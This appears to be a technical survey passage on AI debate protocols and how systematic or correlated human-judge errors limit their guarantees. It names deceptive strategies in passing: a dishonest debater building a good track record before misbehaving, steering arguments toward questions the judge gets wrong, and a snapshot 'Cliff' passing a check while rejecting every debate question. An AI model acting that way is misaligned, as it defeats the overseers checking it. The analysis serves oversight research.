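Testing judges individually would show 60% accuracy in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing several judges' answers to the same questions.

Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, to make a computation less dependent on individual answers. This helps if some judges were tired or misread a sentence, but not if they all make the same mistake, as the three judges did who thought 91 was prime.

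The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the independence of evidence as an open problem. An AI system might support a claim with many arguments that look separate but rest on the same source, which would make people too confident in the claim. The Institute also writes that human judges' biases are "highly correlated across time and across different judges". It gives no figures, and the size of the correlation matters because even a small one limits what a majority vote can do.

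The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* (2026) works out that limit for prover-estimator debate, where a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence makes an argument less fragile. Its author says that nobody who works on debate has reviewed the argument, but the arithmetic is standard. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges reduce the variance of the average as much as

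$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. With $\rho = 0.01$, this number never rises above 100, even with ten billion judges.

The post also considers the worst case. If each judge is wrong with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, then as the number of judges grows, the chance that the majority is wrong can be as high as

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + (\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

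If judges are right 60% of the time and their answers have a correlation of 0.01, the majority of a million judges can still get about 19% of questions wrong. This can happen if 19% of the questions are slightly misleading, so that each judge is right just under half the time on those and about 62% of the time on the rest. Few people would notice such a pattern in a sample of ratings.

The author suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and refusing to rely on a majority vote when this bound is too high. That requires a record of cases where someone eventually learned the right answer. The author also points out that a patient debater could behave well until it has built a good track record.

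In Theorem 6.2, the effect of shared errors depends on whether they stay the same. If 90% of raters always misjudge take-home exams, their answers can still be independent draws from a population that is mostly wrong. The theorem still holds, an honest Alice predicts the 90%, and asking 20 million people confirms her figure. The mistake is then part of the language the protocol accepts. UK AISI and Anthropic mean errors like this when they call systematic human error a weak point for debate.

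The theorem no longer applies if the raters share an error that comes and goes. Suppose all raters follow the news, and their view of a study depends on what they read that morning. On 60% of days they all see a clear flaw, and on the other 40% none do. The overall probability that a rater sees a flaw is 60%, so an honest Alice says 60%. But the verifier collects its answers in one day and measures either 100% or 0%. Both differ from 60% by far more than the tolerance, so Alice loses whenever Bob objects. If she had said 100%, she would have won on 60% of days.

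A slow change in opinion can also defeat the verifier. Suppose 75% of raters saw a flaw in the study when the models were in training, and 76% see one when she asks. With $K = 1$, that change of one percentage point is six times the tolerance.

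## Which computations stay correct when some of the judge's answers are wrong?

If a judging procedure's verdicts depend on the judge, it can't stay correct under every mistake the judge might make. If $M$'s verdict on each claim were the same whatever the oracle answered, $L(M, O)$ would be the same set for every $O$, and a developer could replace the judge with a program that always answers "yes". Uwe Schöning studied programs with this property in 1985 and called them robust. Suppose a program has to work out whether a sudoku has a solution. It asks an oracle what belongs in each empty square and checks the completed grid. If the grid obeys the rules, the program answers "yes". Otherwise, it discards the advice and tries every possibility. A good oracle makes the program faster, but a bad one can't change its answer, because whether a solution exists depends only on the puzzle.

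In the debate theorems, the judge's answers determine the right verdict, so changing the answers must be able to change the verdict. If two judges lead $M$ to opposite verdicts on a claim, then replacing the first judge's answers with the second's, one at a time, must flip the verdict at some step. At that step, a single answer decides the claim. A procedure can therefore be robust only for some judges and claims, those where flipping the verdict would take more changed answers than the judge gets wrong.

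### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate theorists first needed such a condition because of dishonest debaters. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

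Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but he has to say which one. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about it is true and she wins. If he guesses right, she divides that range into ten again. He would need about 300 lucky guesses in a row to reach the factor.

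This is the same obfuscated arguments problem that defeats the two-level debate about machine intuitions. Beth Barnes described the prime-number example in 2020, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation had also emerged naturally in earlier experiments. The judge in this example can be perfect, since the last question is only whether one number divides another. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument, which she can't do with $10^{300}$ possible factors.

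### Estimating instead of accusing

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob only has to say how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
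3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too high or too low. She gains if his new estimates imply a correction in that direction, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with it at higher stakes.
5. After $d$ rounds, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

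Bob can say that the 600-digit number is certainly not prime, and that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent, and Alice can't tell which range to challenge either. If she picks one without the factor, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split it is off by only one point, so she has almost nothing to gain.

A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. Suppose the number is prime and Alice offers the same ten ranges. Bob says it is composite and again spreads his doubt evenly across them. Each of his estimates is off by only 10 points, although his overall conclusion is completely wrong. The protocol can't distinguish this true argument from the false one, so it has to reject both.

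Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that are **$\rho$-stable**. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let $M_D$ be the agreed rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. Now replace $z$ with random answers $z'$, each of which is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable at this step if, for every $\epsilon$ and every such $z'$,

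$$\mathbb{P}[M_D(z') \neq M_D(z)] \leq \rho\,\epsilon.$$

If a conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, $\rho$ is 10, because making exactly one of them false, chosen at random, changes each answer with probability 1/10 and always changes the conclusion. With $q$ sub-claims, $\rho$ never has to be more than $q$, so the condition is useful only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$.

$\rho$ is small when a majority is well above half. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, Bob can deny that most do only by doubting at least 17 of the 66 at once. However he spreads this doubt, he must give at least one of them a probability 26 points too low, and Alice can pick that paper.

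The errors in $z'$ may coincide in any pattern, so the condition is stricter than one about independent errors. The early preprint's definition was wrong because it measured changes in conditional probabilities. By that measure, spreading doubt evenly over ten ranges is a large change, because once nine ranges are known not to contain the factor, the tenth must contain it. The corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim without conditioning on the others.

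### What the prover-estimator theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves, and only the first needs stability.

- **Completeness:** Suppose Alice can answer every sub-claim that comes up and her argument is $\rho$-stable throughout. Then she has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness:** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error $\eta$.

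Alice therefore loses the debate if her argument is unstable, even if it is correct. But she needs only one stable argument for her claim. To show that a prime number is prime, for example, she could offer the results of 99 Miller–Rabin tests with different random settings. The number passes all of them, while a composite number would almost certainly fail most. Fifty of the results would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is about 2.

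Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. In that equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. The guarantee is an average over questions, so her answer to any particular question could still be wrong.

Bob's computing needs are the weak point. The proof builds him from a circuit that may consult Alice's strategy at every gate, and the bound on its size is

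$$O\!\left(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2\right).$$

$2^{3q}$ is 512 with three sub-claims per step, about a billion with ten, and a 90-digit number with 99. The theorem is meant for a small, constant $q$, so it gives no practical bound for a single step that polls 99 papers, even though scientific literature is the paper's example of a stable argument. The proof also shows only that this Bob exists, and finding him by its method would require knowing the correct answers in advance. UK AISI lists both the circuit size and the exponential-time construction among its open problems.

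The theorem protects against lies from either debater, but it takes the judge's final answer as the truth. Stability still says something about a mistaken judge. If each answer at the bottom has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of differing from the intended one, each conclusion one level up is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, and after $d$ levels the bound is

$$\rho^d\,\epsilon,$$

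provided that the argument is stable at the intended answers. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, the factor is 1,024. A judge who errs on 0.01% of the bottom questions could give the wrong overall verdict about 10% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound exceeds 100% and promises nothing.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues describe $M$ as a circuit of logic gates, some of which query the oracle. They call a computation with $\ell$ queries **$\varepsilon$-robust** if, for every claim, changing up to $\varepsilon\ell$ of the answers leaves the verdict the same.

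Changing one answer can also change which questions $M$ asks later. Suppose $M$ begins the caffeine review by asking the judge whether a take-home exam counts as a final exam, and the answer determines what it asks about 400 of the studies. If somebody changes that first answer, $M$ asks 400 different questions, and the judge answers them truthfully. Chen and colleagues count this as one change, so a robust $M$ must still reach the same verdict. This rules out procedures in which everything else depends on an early question.

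Once a computation is robust, a single prover can convince the verifier without an opponent:

1. Alice runs $M$ and writes down all $\ell$ questions and answers. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that she can't change it later.
2. She proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint, and that $M$ asks exactly these questions and accepts if it gets these answers.
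3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ positions in the list at random. Alice reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the questions to the judge.
4. The verifier accepts if every answer matches.

Step 2 avoids the impossibility result for single provers because the answers are now ordinary data, so the computation that Alice proves things about contains no oracle. The spot check tests whether the data are true.

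Suppose $M$ asks 10,000 questions and is 1%-robust. The verifier checks 200 of the answers. If Alice has falsified more than 100 answers, she goes undetected with probability at most 13%, and checking 460 answers brings this below 1%. If she has falsified 100 or fewer, she may well go undetected, but the false answers can't change the verdict.

Chen and colleagues give four protocols with different assumptions. The table omits logarithmic factors, and $2^{-\sigma}$ is the allowed probability that a cheat succeeds.

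| What the protocol assumes | Cheating prover it withstands | Questions to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | Unlimited computing power | About $\sigma/\varepsilon$ |
| Robust, with questions in $d$ successive levels | Unlimited computing power | About $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ |
| Robust, with cryptography | Polynomial time | $2/\varepsilon$ per run |
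| The judge is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial time | 1 |

The second protocol has to check both that Alice asked the right questions and that she reported the right answers. The verifier works backwards from the last level, asking her at each stage to prove that the questions follow from the answers before them. She could try to use slightly different versions of the early answers in successive proofs. To prevent this, she must send a checksum for each level at the start. No two lists of answers close to the true one share a checksum, so she has to keep to a single version.

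### When the judge is the one who errs

The spot check is designed to catch a lying prover, but the same definition covers a mistaken judge. Suppose $M$ is $\varepsilon$-robust with the intended answers $O^*$, and the real judge $O$ gives an unintended answer to at most $\varepsilon\ell$ of the questions $M$ asks. Start with $O^*$ and change an answer whenever the real judge would answer differently. This reproduces the run with $O$ and takes at most $\varepsilon\ell$ changes, so

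$$M^O(x) = M^{O^*}(x).$$

If this holds for every claim, $L(M, O) = L(M, O^*)$, and a verdict that is correct for the judge's answers is also correct for the intended answers. The count includes any question that $M$ asks only because of an earlier mistake. The errors can be random or systematic, as long as there are few enough on each claim.

However, Alice's lies and the judge's mistakes both count toward the number of wrong answers a procedure can tolerate. Suppose the procedure with 10,000 questions tolerates 100 wrong answers and its questions are fixed in advance. If the judge gets 60 of them wrong, Alice needs only 41 lies in the right places to overturn the intended verdict. The verifier then has to check 500 answers instead of 200 to catch her as reliably as before. If the judge gets 100 wrong, one lie may be enough.

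As in the 2023 protocol, robustness doesn't protect an honest Alice from her own wrong predictions. If 0.1% of her predictions are wrong, a check of 200 answers will include at least one of them about 18% of the time, and the verifier will then reject her. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need a larger sample to tell honest errors from lies.

### Why repeating questions may not help

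Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question, but leave open how to turn this into a theorem about robustness. Simple repetition doesn't work for a procedure in which every answer must be "yes".

Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, and $M$ accepts it only if all of them are acceptable. One changed answer can reverse the verdict. If $M$ instead asks 11 people about each passage and takes the majority, it asks 11,000 questions. A liar who wants to hide one bad passage then has to change six answers about it, or 0.055% of the total. The verifier needs about 3,700 spot checks to detect such a small fraction, while asking one person about each passage would take only 1,000 questions. With more people per passage, the number of checks rises towards 4,000.

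Repetition does help against independent slips by the judges, but it fails against a prover who can put all her lies in one place.

Chen and colleagues also use the contract example to introduce the problem, and they require every passage to be correct, so the task as stated isn't robust. A developer could accept contracts in which 95% of the passages are sound, but that is a different set of contracts, and a bad clause in the other 5% may be the one that matters.

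UK AISI asks whether debate could use ideas from threshold theorems, which show how to run a long computation reliably on unreliable parts by building error correction into every step. Nobody has such a theorem for arguments in ordinary language.

### A judge described by a polynomial

The last protocol in the table puts no condition on $M$, but it requires the judge's answers to come from a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. The verifier must be able to query that polynomial at any point of the field.

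Alice commits to two polynomials. The first, $G$, lists her questions, so $G(i)$ is question $i$. The second, $F$, lists the answers, so if she is honest, $F(u) = O(G(u))$ at every point $u$. The verifier picks one random $u$, gets $G(u)$ and $F(u)$ from Alice, and queries the oracle at $G(u)$. If any of her answers is false, $F(u)$ and $O(G(u))$ are different low-degree polynomials. They can agree at only a tiny fraction of points, so this single query will almost certainly reveal a mismatch.

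Like the proof of IP = PSPACE, Chen and colleagues' protocol requires the judge to answer a question about a random point of a field, which a human can't do. They suggest using the protocol for databases, and as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

A single wrong answer from the judge also violates the condition, so the theorem no longer applies. Two different polynomials of degree $k$ agree on at most $k$ questions. If the intended answers to a billion questions fit a polynomial of low degree, a judge who gets all but one of them right can't fit any polynomial of similarly low degree.

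### Choosing a sub-claim by its weight

Li and colleagues return to two debaters and simplify Bob's job further. He no longer has to estimate anything about the sub-claims' truth. He looks only at how Alice's argument fits together:

1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ sub-claims and states an answer to each. Her answers must combine, by the agreed rule, into the answer she gave for the claim.
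2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. After $d$ levels, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure of sensitivity is **fractional block sensitivity**. Call a set of Alice's answers a *sensitive block* if changing all of them together would reverse her conclusion. Give each answer $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$ so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1, and make the total as small as possible. The smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity:

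$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{q} t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is $\rho$-stable exactly when this number, worked out at the correct answers, is at most $\rho$.

If Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her claim, a sensitive block must include at least 17 of those 66. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the rest get 0, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give 4, which is the limit as the number of papers grows and the supporting share stays at two-thirds. If she says 50 papers support it, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

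Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. They weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most $\rho$, so Bob lands on a false one with probability at least $1/\rho$. He doesn't need to know which answers are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them. Over $d$ levels, a false claim loses with probability at least

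$$\rho^{-d}.$$

An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, so one loss in a series of debates is enough to reject her claim. For a tree of five levels and 99 branches, the table compares the number of bottom-level questions with the number of debates after which Alice should expect to lose once.

| Answers at every step | $\rho$ | $\rho^5$ | All questions in the tree, $99^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
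| 66 of 99 support the claim | 4 | 1,024 | 9.5 billion |
| 50 of 99 support the claim | 50 | 312.5 million | 9.5 billion |
| All 99 must support the claim | 99 | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion |

With $\rho = 4$, about 4,700 debates catch a false claim with 99% probability. Each debate ends in one question for the human judge, who therefore answers about 4,700 questions. The 2023 protocol would need only one human answer for the same tree, but Alice and Bob would have to work through all 9.5 billion questions. Stability saves the debaters time here but requires more answers from the judge.

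This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question and honest play is best whatever the other side does. In the earlier protocol, Bob needed a strategy tailored to Alice's.

### One critical question among many

Chen and colleagues treat all answers alike, while Li and colleagues let Bob check some more closely than others. UK AISI warns that most real computations have at least one step where a mistake makes the result wrong, such as the initial step of interpreting the question. Suppose Alice's claim holds only if she has both interpreted the question correctly and found that most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. Changing only the answer about the interpretation would reverse the result, so a uniform spot check would have to cover all 100 answers.

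Fractional block sensitivity barely changes. The interpretation gets a weight of 1 and the 66 papers keep their weights of 1/17 each, for a total of 4.9. Bob checks the interpretation about one time in five, which is often enough to deter a lie. But if the *judge* is wrong about the interpretation, the verdict is wrong too. A low $\rho$ limits how well a debater can hide a false answer, but we can infer much less from it about how many mistakes the judge can make before the verdict is wrong.

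Bob can watch the critical question only because he knows which one it is. UK AISI points out that the prover-estimator theorems rely on a similar assumption, which it considers unrealistic for debates in natural language.

The judge's errors can also add up through the tree. If 66 of 99 answers are "yes" at every step, overturning the top claim takes 17 changes per step at each of five levels, or $17^5$, which is about 1.4 million of the 9.5 billion bottom answers (0.015%). Mistakes scattered at that rate would almost never overturn any step, but the same number in the worst places would overturn the top claim.

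Even this assumes that the bottom questions are all different. Suppose 17 of the 66 papers used take-home exams, and the judge has to decide once whether a take-home exam counts as a final exam. One wrong answer removes all 17 papers. The step still has $\rho \approx 4$, because $\rho$ is calculated from Alice's 99 sub-claims without accounting for any question they share.

The sensitivity limit also creates a new threshold. With a limit of 4, a majority claim passes if 66 papers support it, but with 65 the sensitivity is 65/16, or just over 4, and Alice loses. Suppose 66 papers deserve a "yes" and the judge wrongly rejects one. This would be harmless under the plain majority rule, but now an honest Alice has only 65 and can't defend her claim, although it is true by both the intended answers and the judge's. At any tally from 34 to 65, she can't win with either the claim or its opposite.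 The protocol doesn't accept a false claim here, but a developer who wants it to tolerate the judge's mistakes has to set a looser limit and run more debates.

### No black-box protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the factor of $\rho^d$ is unavoidable if the judge is a black box. Take a tree of sub-claims whose bottom questions are all different and in which every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. Let an honest Bob and the verifier pool their efforts, see the whole tree, and talk to Alice as much as they like. If they put $m$ questions to the oracle and reach the right verdict with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every possible judge, where $\delta < 1/2$, then

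$$m \geq (1-2\delta)\,\rho^d.$$

With $\rho = 4$, $d = 5$ and a one-third chance of error, they need at least 342 questions.

The proof works like the one about odd and even tallies, with a set of answers in place of a single one. There is a set of the judge's answers that would reverse the verdict if they changed. Bob and the verifier have only a small chance of asking about any of them, so they would probably not notice the change.

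The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the verifier's, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 protocol, in which a person answers at most one question but Bob consults the oracle about the whole computation. The bound also assumes no information about the judge beyond the answers to these questions. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress needs a weaker black-box assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgement.

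### The last question

Even if a full run of $M$ would tolerate a few wrong answers, a mistake in the judge's last answer can change the result of a single debate in either protocol, because nothing else in that debate averages it out.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, suppose the judge has a settled answer to every question, which Alice predicts perfectly, but misstates it 0.1% of the time. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$ levels, a dishonest Alice may lose as few as one debate in 1,024, or just under 0.1%. An honest Alice loses 0.1% of hers to the judge's errors. The verifier can't tell the two apart by counting losses, however many debates it runs. If it rejects Alice after a single loss, an honest Alice has less than a 1% chance of lasting 4,700 debates. The judge's error rate on the last question has to be well below $\rho^{-d}$, so deeper arguments need a more reliable judge.

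Asking the judge the last question several times and taking the majority answer, as in the 2023 protocol, makes such slips much rarer, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently. Suppose Alice claims 66 supporting papers when only 49 deserve a "yes", so that 17 of her answers are lies by the intended standard. If the judge agrees with her about ten of the 17, Bob can catch her only on the other seven, and his chance of winning a one-level debate falls from 26% to 11%. If the judge agrees with her about all 17, Bob has no chance of winning.

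## Can a debate guard against errors whose location is unknown?

In his 2025 post on systematic human errors, Irving proposes letting Bob overwrite some of the judge's answers so that Bob can win even when the judge shares Alice's mistakes.

The proposal rests on an assumption about how many mistakes the judge makes. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over questions, so that each question has a *weight*, the probability that it comes up. Irving's "claim G" is that the judge errs on questions with a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$:

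$$\Pr_{z \sim \mu}[O(z) \neq O^*(z)] \leq \varepsilon.$$

Irving allows the judge's answers to be random, but here each question has one fixed answer. Nobody has to know which questions the judge gets wrong. Irving leaves mistakes in known places to other remedies. For example, if reviewers tend to misjudge take-home exams, a developer can give them an instruction about such exams.

In the robust circuits of Chen and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the questions that $M$ asks, whereas Irving's is a fraction of $\mu$, which may include many questions that $M$ never asks.

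### Letting Bob overwrite the judge

The new rule applies to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

1. Bob picks a set of questions with a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. If the verifier asks the judge a question from Bob's set, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Suppose $\mu$ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions, 99 of which ask whether a particular paper supports some claim about caffeine. With $\varepsilon = 2\%$, Bob may overwrite 20 answers. The judge answers "yes" for 66 of the 99 papers, but 17 of those answers are wrong. Bob changes 17 of the "yes" answers to "no", the tally drops to 49, and Alice loses, as she should.

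Bob doesn't have to know which 17 answers are wrong. He can choose any 17 of the 66, because he is only looking for changes that defeat the claim.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, we can say exactly which claims Alice can win. Consider every oracle $O'$ that differs from the judge on questions with a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$. Alice can win the claims in

$$L_\varepsilon(M, O) = \{\, x : M^{O'}(x) = 1 \text{ for every such } O' \,\}.$$

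If $x$ is in this set, then whatever Bob overwrites, he and Alice are debating $M$ with some oracle $O'$ under which $M$ accepts $x$, so an honest Alice wins by the completeness of ordinary debate. If $x$ is not in the set, $M$ rejects it under some $O'$, and Bob wins by soundness if he overwrites the answers on which $O'$ and $O$ differ. By claim G, the intended answers $O^*$ are one of these oracles, so every claim Alice can win is also in $L(M, O^*)$.

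Bob needs enough computing power to find a suitable $O'$. Against a majority vote, he can take any 17 supporting papers. Against a more complicated procedure, he may have to search through the possible sets of 20 questions, and a pool of 1,000 questions contains about $3 \times 10^{41}$ such sets.

Irving describes the winning claims as those with an argument robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. "Argument" here has to mean a strategy that can respond to Bob's set. Suppose a claim follows from either of two papers, and Bob may overwrite only one answer. He can defeat an argument from either paper, but not from both. If Alice sees his set before she argues, she can argue from the paper he didn't target and win.

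Irving's rule, as stated, also seems to let Bob choose each replacement when the question comes up. Under the 2023 protocol, Alice loses if a disputed entry differs from the judge's answer, so Bob could win by contradicting whatever she had written. The description above holds only if he commits to his replacements when he picks the set.

### True claims that Alice can no longer win

Nobody checks whether Bob's replacements are right. If all 66 papers deserve a "yes", he can still change 20 of them, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. She needs 70 supporting papers at the start to be sure of keeping 50. If she wants to show that most papers don't support the claim, at most 29 can support it. If 30 to 69 papers support the claim, she can't prove either. A developer could run both debates and treat the question as undecided if Alice loses both.

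This drawback is unavoidable if claim G is all that anyone knows about the judge's mistakes. When the judge accepts 66 papers, perhaps all 66 deserve it, or perhaps 17 don't. The judge gives the same answers in both cases, and a dishonest debater in one case can make the arguments that an honest debater would make in the other. A verifier that learns about the papers only from the debate and this judge can't tell the two cases apart. To be sure of never accepting a false claim, it has to reject the claim in both cases.

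Procedures that require every answer to be "yes" are the most vulnerable under the rule. If Bob may overwrite even one answer about a contract's passages, he can get any contract rejected, however good.

### Which questions count towards the limit?

Irving calls his protocol "misleading as stated" because he hasn't said what distribution $\mu$ is. He considers a *natural* distribution, perhaps the questions people normally receive, and the *induced* distribution of questions that reach the judge in debates between trained debaters. Training may lead debaters to ask the judge strange questions that people would rarely encounter.

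Suppose a judge answers a million ordinary questions and gets 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. Suppose also that a debate depends on 1,000 questions, all of which are among those 10,000. The judge then gets all 1,000 wrong, whereas about ten would be wrong if the questions had been drawn at random from the million.

| Distribution that sets Bob's 1% limit | Answers Bob may overwrite | Does claim G hold? | Effect on the debate |
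|---|---|---|---|
| The million ordinary questions | 10,000, which can include all 1,000 in this debate | Yes | Bob can correct every mistake, but he can also defeat any true claim that depends on the judge |
| The 1,000 questions in the debate | 10 | No, the judge is wrong about all of them | Bob can correct ten mistakes, and the other 990 remain |

With the natural distribution, Alice can win only claims that would hold whatever the judge said about those 1,000 questions. To limit Bob to ten of the 1,000, the developer would have to set $\varepsilon$ at 0.001%, and claim G would then require a judge who makes at most ten mistakes in a million ordinary questions. With the induced distribution, Bob's limit is reasonable, but the judge's 99% accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on the questions that matter. Irving therefore concludes that a low error rate on a natural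 distribution isn't enough for safety.

Debaters have a reason to look for such questions, because a dishonest Alice wins more often if her arguments end at questions that the judge gets wrong in her favour. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure similarly concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

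A developer can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording their questions, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. UK AISI's safety case for debate likewise requires good human input "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". But if a developer corrects the judge's mistakes on the recorded questions and resumes training, the debaters may move on to other questions. Bob's limit is also circular, since it depends on which questions come up when both sides play well, and how they play depends on his limit.

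### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob's first move is to pick a set of questions, which in general is far too large to write down. For questions of 1,000 bits, a complete list of which ones he rejects would take $2^{1000}$ bits. Irving suggests letting a copy of Bob serve as the list:

1. The debaters receive the claim, and the developer saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
2. To find out whether a question is in Bob's set, anyone can ask Cliff. The developer resets him to the snapshot after each answer, so he can't remember earlier questions.
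3. The verifier draws questions from $\mu$ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Resetting Cliff makes his answers consistent, for the same reason that separate copies of Alice had to describe one fixed train timetable. Alice and Bob both continue from a point after the snapshot, so they can know what Cliff would do.

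Step 3 takes no human time, because the verifier asks only Cliff. In a sample of 10,000 questions, a Cliff who rejects 1% of $\mu$ will reject about 100, while one who rejects 2% will reject about 200. Chance variation is small compared with this difference, so the verifier can tell the two apart.

But with a natural $\mu$, Cliff can pass this check by rejecting any question that looks as if it came from a debate. If such questions are rare in ordinary life, he will reject almost nothing in the sample but every question in the actual debate. This is within the rules because the set of questions he rejects has a small weight under $\mu$. With an induced $\mu$, the same policy would fail the check.

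*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* has since formally defined proofs in which the verifier can return a model to a saved state. The guarantee requires that nothing that happened after the saved state can affect the model's answer. It would fail if Cliff could keep notes in a file that the developer forgot to reset. The paper uses rewinding for a different purpose, to catch a single prover who misreports the oracle's answers in a robust computation. In its experiment, the oracle was an image classifier, and the verifier typically needed about 76 queries, even for a computation with 67 million. Any mistake by the classifier itself would have counted as a correct answer.

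Irving leaves one difficulty with Cliff open. Cliff has to decide what to reject before the debate begins, so he must already have thought through a great many lines of argument. It would be easier to build the set of things he rejects during the debate, with each branch of the argument getting a share of the total weight. But different branches can depend on the same question. Suppose a claim has ten sub-claims that all depend on whether a take-home exam counts as a final exam. If overwriting that answer counts against every branch's share separately, it counts against Bob ten times. If it counts against only one branch's share, the set in the other nine depends on a decision in a branch that the debate may never reach. Irving says he isn't sure how to build the set during the debate.

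He is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob can then use only sets he can describe efficiently. "Every question about take-home exams" is easy to describe, but mistakes with no pattern may have to be listed one by one. Irving's post mentions upcoming work on such limits in recursive debates. The prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues appeared the following month and fits that description, but its judge is a fixed oracle whose answers nobody can overwrite. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether the estimator in that protocol could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

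### Setting ε without an answer key

Irving wants experiments to be able to test claim G. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how they could, since nobody has correct answers to compare with the judge's for many of the questions people want to ask. A developer could be 95% confident that the judge errs on at most 1% of $\mu$ if it answered about 300 random questions without a mistake, but someone would have to know the correct answers to all 300.

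Irving replied with two suggestions. The first is to put more resources into judging some of the questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and to compare their answers with the usual judge's. The comparison gives some information about $\varepsilon$ if one knows $\mu$, which he concedes is hard. It would reveal mistakes caused by haste or lack of expertise, but not those the experts share.

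Irving's second suggestion is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its intended tasks, and then lower it slightly. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the system is still useful, which may have little to do with how often the judge errs. If the system stops being useful above 0.5% and the judge errs on 3% of questions, the developer will choose an $\varepsilon$ near 0.5%, at which claim G is false.

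Wei Dai also doubted that many claims have robust arguments. In his analogy, the judge is a *halting oracle*, which can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether a program $T$ stops, and $\mu$ gives equal weight to all programs. The answers relevant to $T$ are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove without the oracle that $T$ stops, even though the original oracle has the right answer.

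Wei Dai checked one assumption, that Bob picks his set after seeing the question. Bob does so in the version with Cliff, since the developer takes the snapshot after the debate's question is known. Irving's reply covers only how to set $\varepsilon$, not the analogy. The analogy describes the same problem as the first row of the table above, that Bob can overwrite everything that matters if $\mu$ covers far more than the debate does. Wei Dai said he wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was.

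The developer could choose a $\mu$ concentrated on questions close to $T$, so that Bob can overwrite only a few of them. But the developer would then need evidence that the judge is reliable on that narrow set, and would need a different $\mu$ for each claim.

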